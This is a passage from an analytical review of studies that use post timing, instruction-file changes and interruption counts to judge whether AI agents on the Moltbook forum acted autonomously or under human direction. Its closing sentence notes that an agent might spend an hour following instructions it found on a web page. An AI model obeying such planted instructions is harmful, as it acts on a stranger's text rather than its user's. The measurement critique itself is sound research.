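| Window | Share of authors classed as autonomous |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 2 February | 9.2% |
| 3 to 6 February | 47.9% |
| 7 to 10 February | 39.3% |
| All fourteen days | 15.3% |

Li attributes these swings to a shutdown of the forum in early February, which affected agents differently depending on who ran them. The length of the window could also contribute. An agent that posts every four hours for three days, stops for a week and then resumes is regular while it is active, but irregular over the whole window.

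The posting rates also don't fit the heartbeat explanation well. The autonomous authors posted a median of 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for the human-influenced ones. Li considers this consistent with heartbeats, but describes an interval of at least four hours, which allows at most six heartbeats a day. Authors who post 11 times a day at regular intervals must be following some other schedule, such as a shorter heartbeat or a script.

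### The shutdown as a test of the method

Li acknowledges having no list of posts known to come from people or from agents acting alone, so the main check on the classification is the shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and came back about 44 hours later, on 3 February. It had reset every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. If the classification is right, human-influenced and autonomous authors should have returned at different times.

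Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall. Li explains that regular agents had to wait until their operators noticed the outage. Elsewhere in the same version, Li reports the jump to 47.9 per cent autonomous authors in the days after the restart and explains that heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. Both figures could be correct, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but the explanations contradict each other. If either order of return counts as support for the method, the shutdown does not test it.

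Another weakness of the comparison is that the figure of 36.9 per cent appears in both versions but fits only the earlier one, whose overall share was 36.8 per cent. Using the later version's overall share of 54.8 per cent reduces the difference from 51 points to 33.

The shutdown also affects the scores it is meant to check. Anyone who posted both before and after it has at least one gap of about 44 hours, and as the table of posting patterns shows, one such gap can push a punctual agent's score above 1.0. Li's method removes gaps shorter than a second, but its description includes no correction for the outage, so returning authors may look irregular simply because they returned. The length of the outage is also uncertain. The method section gives its start as 17:35 on 31 January, which would make it about 68 hours long, while the introduction gives 1 February, which fits the 44 hours.

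The earlier version also supported its timing classes with data on ownership and content. The share of agents whose owners' Twitter accounts had no followers rose from 18.3 per cent among the most regular authors to 28.5 per cent among the most irregular. A score for promotional and similar content also rose with irregularity. The effects were small, but Li argued that random variation alone would not produce a systematic relation between the timing classes and content or ownership.

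That relation is absent from the 12 February version, where neither content nor ownership is significantly associated with timing. Li now interprets this as a sign that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but by the reasoning in the earlier version, it is evidence against the classification. Li cautions that the study went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

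### Who started the viral posts

Li's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. For each of six themes, Li identified the first author to use its keywords, and none of these authors was clearly autonomous. Three (for consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency) had irregular timing, the first author of anti-human posts was ambiguous at 0.881, and two could not be classified.

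If only 15.3 per cent of authors count as autonomous, four authors drawn at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 per cent of the time. The sample is therefore too small to show that viral themes came from human-influenced authors more often than other posts did.

Li also compares how common each theme was before and after the shutdown, assuming that themes needing human effort would fade. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total. But phrases such as "my human" also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent, and Li attributes those to the forum's own suggestions to agents. A decline after the shutdown is therefore not specific to posts that people prompted.

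People may still have written or requested many of the viral posts. Li cites an investigation by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. His findings are direct evidence about particular posts and don't depend on timing.

### Irregular timing as a sign of automation

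*Form Without Function* applies the same measure to Moltbook and draws the opposite conclusion. It covers 40 days, up to 9 March, and looks at the 100 most active agents that were still active at the end. It combines posts and comments and counts an agent as irregular at 0.7 or higher, a threshold that 99 of the 100 agents met. The median gap for these agents was under four minutes, and the busiest one produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person could do this, so the study interprets the pattern as the work of programs that act in rapid bursts and then sit idle.

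The choice of which events to count can produce this disagreement on its own. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, publishes one post and then writes ten comments, five seconds apart. The gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of zero, so Li would call it autonomous. If comments are counted too, the coefficient is about 3.2, well into the most irregular category. Li excludes comments because agents often write them in reaction to others, which would make even a scheduled agent look irregular. Together, excluding comments and removing gaps under a second discard most of the bursts on which the automation verdict depends.

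The studies also select agents differently. Li's classification includes any account with five posts, while *Form Without Function* covers only the most prolific accounts, where automation is most likely, so its figure of 99 in 100 is not an estimate for the whole forum.

*Form Without Function* also compares the gaps between agents' actions with those a simple reactive agent would produce. If an agent reads a stream of posts from many independent authors and decides separately whether to respond to each one, its actions should roughly follow a Poisson process. The 545,833 gaps did not fit this model, since about 26 per cent were shorter than a second and the long gaps were longer than the model predicts. This shows that the agents' actions came in batches, but not whether a person, a heartbeat or a script started each batch.

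### Changes to the instruction files

From archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, *Form Without Function* dated six changes and compared activity before and after each one. Five had visible effects:

| Date (2026) | Change | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Check the forum every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
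| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle to verify new posts, and looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time has passed | Posts per day fell by 48% |

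These are before-and-after comparisons on a forum that was changing quickly, so other causes may have contributed. The change on 25 February combined two measures, and the study can't separate their effects. The limits of 8 February give clearer evidence because the effect closely matches the rule. New agents made far fewer comments on their first day, while the number of posts, which the limits hardly restricted, stayed nearly the same.

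The changes of 5 and 8 February fall within the fourteen days Li studied. An agent that immediately followed the new schedule and posted at every check would match the fifth pattern in the posting-pattern table, with a score of 1.24. Li's test would count following the forum's file as human influence on the individual agent.

More generally, an agent may act at regular intervals because its environment determines when it acts. Formal autonomy measures that condition on the environment would not count a rhythm as autonomy if the environment fully accounts for it, but the coefficient of variation counts it in full.

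### What regularity and speed can establish

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts that regular timing is a useful sign of automation across a population, since a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle whether posting is automated, but irregular timing is only evidence that a person wrote the posts. An agent may act off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because a service limited its requests and it had to retry, or because its owner closed the laptop or ran out of credit. It may also check the forum and decide not to post.

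Lewis therefore looks for timing that no person could produce. The agent eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19 per cent of the gaps between them were shorter than a second. Two of its comments, each over 700 characters long, appeared less than a millisecond apart. Lewis concludes from such patterns that no person was operating the account by hand.

Fast posting shows that software sent the posts, but it does not rule out a person choosing their content or timing. Li attributes four accounts to an operation under human control. Those accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of all comments in the first ten days, with a median of 12 seconds between their comments on the same post. 10a Labs attributes two spam campaigns to people using agent accounts. One of the campaigns peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute.

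Regular timing is also inconclusive evidence of autonomy. Li concedes that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. An ordinary script that posts the same advertisement every four hours would have a coefficient of variation of zero, the most autonomous score possible, though it makes no decisions. Lewis's rule therefore holds for automation, which regular timing can establish, but neither regular nor irregular timing can establish autonomy in the sense of the previous section.

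An operator who has the agent's log doesn't need to infer any of this from public posts. If the log labels heartbeats correctly, it shows which posts followed a heartbeat and which followed a message from a person. The operator can then estimate how much the messages help predict the posts once the heartbeats are known.

### Messages to the operator and working time

Two other measures are based on how much an agent involves people while it works. The first is the number of messages the agent sends its operator during a run of fixed length, such as ten cycles of its loop. Fewer messages suggest the agent manages on its own. The second is how long the agent works without interruption, which is the measure used in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

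Which of two agents seems more independent can depend on whether messages are counted per cycle or per hour. Suppose agent A sends two messages in ten cycles that take five hours, and agent B sends four messages in ten cycles that take 20 hours. A seems more independent per cycle, with 0.2 messages against B's 0.4, but B seems more independent per hour, with 0.2 messages against A's 0.4. Counting messages also treats a request for permission the same as a progress report, although only the request means that the agent needs a person to continue.

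Working time can likewise rank agents differently from a count of steps. In the coding logs of Zhu and colleagues, the model's median generation time and the median tool-call time add up to about six seconds. An agent that takes 100 steps at this pace would work for ten minutes. An agent that takes only five steps, one of which runs an hour-long test, would work for just over an hour.

Working time is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Ranking two agents by steps and by working time gives the same order if their step times are similar. The order reverses if the agent with fewer steps takes longer per step by a factor greater than the ratio of the step counts. Reversals should be common between agents doing different kinds of work, because a few slow tool calls account for most of the tool time in real logs. They are less likely between agents that do the same tasks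 with the same tools, but even then a faster model or server shortens the working time without changing what the agent does.

Both measures need a rule for idle time. A Moltbook agent whose owner goes on holiday may run for two weeks without a message from a person, but be active for only a few minutes after each heartbeat. If the heartbeats are four hours apart, its uninterrupted operation lasts 14 days with idle time included and a few hours without it. A count of steps leaves out idle time.

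An agent's score also depends on its user. Someone who approves every command by hand will interrupt an agent more often than someone who allows all commands in advance, even if the agent behaves the same way. A long working time can therefore reflect a permissive setting, and a short one can mean that the agent finished quickly.

Neither measure shows what influenced the agent while it worked. An agent could run for an hour without a message from its user and spend that hour following instructions it found on a web page.
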